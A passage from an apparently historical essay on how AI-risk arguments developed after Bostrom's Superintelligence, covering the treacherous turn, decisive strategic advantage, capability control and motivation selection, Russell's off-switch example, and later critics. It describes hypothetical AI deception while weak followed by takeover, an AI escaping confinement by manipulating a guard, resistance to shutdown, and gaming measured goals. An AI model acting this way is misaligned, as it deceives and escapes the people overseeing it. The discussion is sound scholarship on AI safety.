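Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, looked for evidence that more effort, roughly measured by funding, produces faster progress. She found surprisingly little sign of a strong relationship. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suggested in 2015 that intelligence might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He acknowledged this was an informed guess. The comparison with whales is fairly weak, because evolution did not select them for science or engineering, but nobody had shown that the wall did not exist.

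Bostrom called the power in the second step a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a one-week takeoff long before the rival started, but during a twenty-year takeoff the rival would follow close behind. Hanson repeated his objection from 2008 that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of everyone else.

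A lead also matters only if someone uses it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years and did not conquer the world. Bostrom discussed this case and thought an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it would not face the same internal divisions or moral doubts as a government.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called the problem in the fourth step the *treacherous turn*. An AI with a bad goal does better by cooperating while it is weak, because people trust and release systems that behave well. It turns on them only when it is strong enough to win. He also thought experience could mislead people. Early systems would cause accidents because they were not intelligent enough, and each better version would be safer. People would conclude that more intelligence means more safety, and would be wrong once a system was strong enough to turn on them.

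The argument works only if the deception is very good. Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to be safe or treacherous. If both kinds always behave perfectly in tests, the chance of treachery is still 50 per cent after a thousand days of good behaviour. But if a treacherous system gave itself away on 1 per cent of days, a hundred days of good behaviour would reduce the chance to about 27 per cent, and a thousand to less than 0.01 per cent.

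In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) argued that both the treacherous turn and the decisive strategic advantage depend on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without the jump, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, and could learn from these failures. One reader replied that a visible fault might still be hard to fix, and that people might keep using a faulty system because it was useful enough. This is a good reply, since companies often sell software with known faults, but it changes the argument by assuming that people would ignore a warning rather than never get one.

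Language models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which is the kind of ability Bostrom's argument requires. But researchers discovered this early enough to study it, as we would expect from Adamczewski's argument.

### Limiting the machine or shaping its motives

Bostrom divided remedies into *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes what it tries to do. In their 2013 report, Sotala and Yampolskiy had made much the same division between external constraints and internal design.

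For capability control, the makers could confine the AI, reward it for cooperating, deny it computing power or information, or set tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom thought these measures were at best temporary, because they work only until the AI finds a way round them. They also make the AI less useful. An AI deprived of information, for instance, can't give good advice on subjects it knows nothing about.

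For motivation selection, the makers could write down rules or goals for the AI, or give it modest goals that would leave most of the world unaffected. They could start with something that already has decent motives, such as a computer copy of a human brain, and make it more intelligent. Or they could tell the AI how to work out the right goal instead of stating it, as in Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what humanity would want. In Bostrom's account, one of these methods had to work before capability control failed. Brundage noted that Bostrom had not developed any of the better methods in enough detail for anyone to build them soon, but thought Bostrom had shown clearly why the simple ones would fail.

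Brundage was less impressed by Bostrom's advice to governments and companies. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which technologies he meant. He also wanted AI projects to collaborate, without explaining how to get competing companies to invest in each other.

### How later authors used the argument

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, began *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a company team that secretly builds a superintelligent AI and uses it to take over the world, first by making money and then through media and politics. The AI obeys the team, so the story is about people who gain too much power. In a version told in a later chapter, the AI escapes by imitating a guard's dead wife, a more vivid form of Vinge's prisoner who gets free by giving helpful advice. Tegmark then described twelve possible futures, some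 pleasant, whereas Bostrom had concentrated on avoiding disaster.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) returned to Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes. Wiener assumed that people would give the machine a purpose. Russell thought this assumption was the mistake, and that the whole field made it, because AI researchers normally build machines to pursue whatever objective someone specifies. He proposed machines that try to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from how people behave.

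He illustrated the advantage with a robot, Robbie, that is considering booking a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If Robbie books at once, the average result is +10. If it first gives Harriet the chance to switch it off, she will do so in the 40 per cent of cases where she would dislike the hotel, for a result of 0. In the other 60 per cent the average is +30, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30, or +18. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, Robbie therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

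Robbie has less reason to consult Harriet as it learns. If it were sure that the booking was worth between +5 and +15, it would expect +10 whether it consulted her or not, so it would act without asking if asking were even slightly inconvenient. This is dangerous only if Robbie is confidently wrong, but designers would still have to make sure that it does not become certain too easily.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is mostly about existing systems. Christian, a science writer, reported on programs that had learned prejudice from their data and on others that had found ways to score points without doing the intended task. He treated these as small examples of Wiener's problem. They are better evidence than a story about paperclips for the claim that designers often fail to say what they mean. But they don't show that a machine would resist correction, since people could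 retrain or withdraw all of them.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, compared AI with other dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, against 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These were his own judgements, not calculations, but they gave readers specific figures to dispute.

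In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that developers grow modern AI systems through training, without understanding the result, so they can't reliably choose the systems' goals. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky had wanted a small team to design a Friendly AI. Now he and Soares wanted an international ban on building superintelligence, which is close to the relinquishment Bill Joy had called for in 2000. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement from their institute, says that the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Goertzel had asked SIAI to justify this strong claim in 2010. The argument from training is new and meets part of his request, but the step from unreliable goals to near-certain extinction still relies on instrumental convergence and on people failing to correct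 the machine in time.

| Book | Arguments from before 2014 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Barrat (2013) | Good's explosion, Vinge on competition and confinement, Omohundro's drives | Presents them through interviews and stories |
| Bostrom (2014) | Good's explosion, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, confinement, extrapolated volition | Joins them into one argument and classifies the remedies |
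| Tegmark (2017) | Good's explosion, confinement, instrumental convergence | Adds people who misuse an obedient AI, and a wide range of futures |
| Russell (2019) | Wiener on purposes, Omohundro on the off switch, Butler and Forster | Makes the machine uncertain about its goal |
| Christian (2020) | Wiener on purposes | Uses failures of existing systems |
| Ord (2020) | Instrumental convergence, existential risk | Compares AI with other dangers and gives odds |
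| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Orthogonality, instrumental convergence | Bases the argument on how developers train AI, and asks for a ban |

### What dropped out

Gradual dependence, which had worried Butler, Forster and Cade, had only a small part in Bostrom's main argument, though he did consider slower routes to loss of control. One chapter considers a world with many competing AIs and compares human workers with horses, whose numbers collapsed when engines replaced them. He also imagined a rich civilisation in which nobody is conscious, which he called "a Disneyland without children". George Eliot had described nearly the same thing in 1879. But readers mostly remembered the scenario in which one machine quickly takes over.

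Later authors returned to the concern about dependence. Russell discussed *The Machine Stops* and warned that people who rely on machines for everything may stop learning how to run their civilisation. In 2019 the researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual failure that combined dependence with badly stated goals. As Burden and colleagues summarise it, people hand more and more work to AI systems trained on things that can be measured. A system trained to reduce *reported* crime, for example, might do so by making crimes harder to report. The figures keep improving while people lose the ability to see or change what is happening. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others, is entirely about Christiano's concern with slow loss of influence.

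Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers tasks such as judging or counselling was taken up less. Russell came closest in arguing against giving robots human form and against using machines in roles that depend on human contact. Christian covered software that helps judges decide whom to release, but he mainly asked whether its scores were fair and accurate, while Weizenbaum would have asked why a computer was involved. That question is not about control, so it fits poorly into this literature.

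Moravec's welcome for machine successors also disappeared from these books as a recommendation, although Tegmark included it among his twelve futures.

### Why did attention change after 2014?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the obvious explanation for why concerns about AI safety came to be taken more seriously. Even Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which finds the case for doom unconvincing, says that the book did more than any other to move them from "silly" to "serious". The article also says that legislators took an interest mainly because OpenAI had passed two of Bostrom's milestones, "oracles" and "genies". Bostrom was comparing types of AI, not listing milestones, but the remark suggests a different explanation, that the technology had improved.

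The order of events is another reason not to give *Superintelligence* all the credit. Russell chaired his panel in Beijing in August 2013. In spring 2014, a few months before the book came out, he, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article warning that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". They may have already known Bostrom's work, but the published book can't have prompted them.

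Famous supporters brought publicity. Bill Gates recommended the book, and in October 2014 Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". But Warwick's experience suggests that publicity is not enough by itself, and it could even get in the way. Brundage complained about op-eds that claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI couldn't do, when Bostrom had argued that the work should start decades before machines with those abilities existed. Musk's money had a clearer effect. He gave $10 million for research on AI safety, including $1.5 million towards a centre led by Bostrom. The gift was a hundred times the sum Thiel had offered to match in SIAI's donation drive, which ended in February 2006.

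The money followed a conference in January 2015 and an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research that the letter supported. They began with employment, driverless cars, weapons and privacy, and only then turned to machines that might surpass people. They divided the technical work into four parts:

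- verification, or "Did I build the system right?"
- validity, or "Did I build the right system?"
- security against people who want to manipulate it
- control, or "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. On control, the paper cited Omohundro and Bostrom on why a machine might avoid being switched off, and called for research on systems that wouldn't.

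The document gave AI researchers something to prove or build, which most earlier warnings had not. It was also easy to sign. Russell and his colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which makes sense even if the house will probably not burn down. Someone who thought a takeover very unlikely could agree with that, or could sign because they cared about driverless cars, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many researchers feared losing control. Russell and his colleagues presented their work as a continuation of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, and quoted both its scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its request for more research.

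Bart Selman, who had co-chaired that panel, gave a different main reason for the change. In slides from about this time, he recalled that the panel had seen no need for urgent action and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed this to a series of events, above all that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would give the machine information about its surroundings. Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, all these methods became more useful at once. He added that the basic ideas behind the neural networks involved dated from the 1980s but had needed far more computing power and data, and that few people had predicted their success.

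Selman knew the people he was describing and had helped write the sceptical report of 2009, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the change. But he was explaining why researchers came to expect faster progress, which could equally have made them worry about unemployment or surveillance. He reported no consensus on what to do.

The AI researcher David Krueger was already worried about human extinction when he began a master's degree in Bengio's group at Montreal in 2013. He later recalled that his fellow students looked at him as if he were crazy when he mentioned it. In his account, the discussion got going only after *Superintelligence* appeared. Most researchers found the press coverage ignorant and annoying, and engaged with the subject because they felt they had to defend themselves. When Bengio sent the group an article criticising the open letter, Krueger disagreed, and the exchange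 ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

Krueger has campaigned on the issue for years, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and considers the arguments against his position poor, so his descriptions of other people's reasoning need some caution. His account is still useful because it quotes an email he wrote at the time and includes details that don't fit a simple story. A 2012 course on neural networks, not a book, persuaded him that human-level AI might be decades away instead of a century. He also remembers that colleagues discounted Russell because they saw him as representing an older kind of AI.

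Progress in machine learning therefore seems the best explanation for when researchers began arguing, and the book for what they argued about. Bengio's later career fits this explanation. He read the arguments in 2014 and 2015 and was not convinced, but he became one of the best-known advocates of precautions after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Without the earlier literature, though, he and others would have had to work out for themselves what might go wrong. It is hard to say how long that would have taken, since Turing and Wiener had done it with much less evidence.

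### Did the books narrow the argument?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the focus on rogue superintelligence has misled people. Many people find a rogue machine implausible and so dismiss the whole risk. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, by making terrible weapons easier to build. He also thinks that much alignment research makes the danger worse, because it helps developers build more capable systems. If he is right, a machine that perfectly obeys its user could be as dangerous as one that obeys nobody, and solving Bostrom's control problem would not be enough.

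Other critics objected that the books drew attention away from present harms. Brundage, who admired *Superintelligence*, pointed out that AI already affected billions of people and that governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever came. Within a few years, researchers working on bias and surveillance had largely separated from those working on extinction risk.

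Adamczewski found that by 2019 people gave more varied reasons for working on AI risk, including misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes human values, and that most had made their case in less detail than Bostrom. One reader suggested that these concerns were not new and that the people who held them had simply joined the same community.

Defenders of *Superintelligence* can reply that nobody could test the argument properly while it was scattered across blogs and conference papers. Once the book put it in one place, critics could attack particular steps. Christiano argued that a sudden jump is unlikely because a slightly worse version usually precedes any important technology. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services instead of a single agent with its own goals.

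The philosopher Ben Garfinkel criticised the use of instrumental convergence, arguing that even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power, the goals that developers actually choose might not. Most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open, because only one arrangement has them all closed, yet airlines don't fly with open windows, since engineers choose designs for a reason. The comparison works as long as developers can tell what goal they have chosen, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can yet see a trained system's goals the way an engineer can see an open window.

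Burden and colleagues think that this criticism improved the argument. They think it turned out not to need a sudden jump, and that its other assumptions remained plausible. The conclusion changed too. Bostrom had presented catastrophe as the likely default, while the most rigorous assessment that Burden and colleagues knew of in 2023 put the chance of one by 2070 at 5 per cent. This change counts against the suspicion, which a sceptic might have, that people dropped a premise but kept a conclusion they had already chosen.
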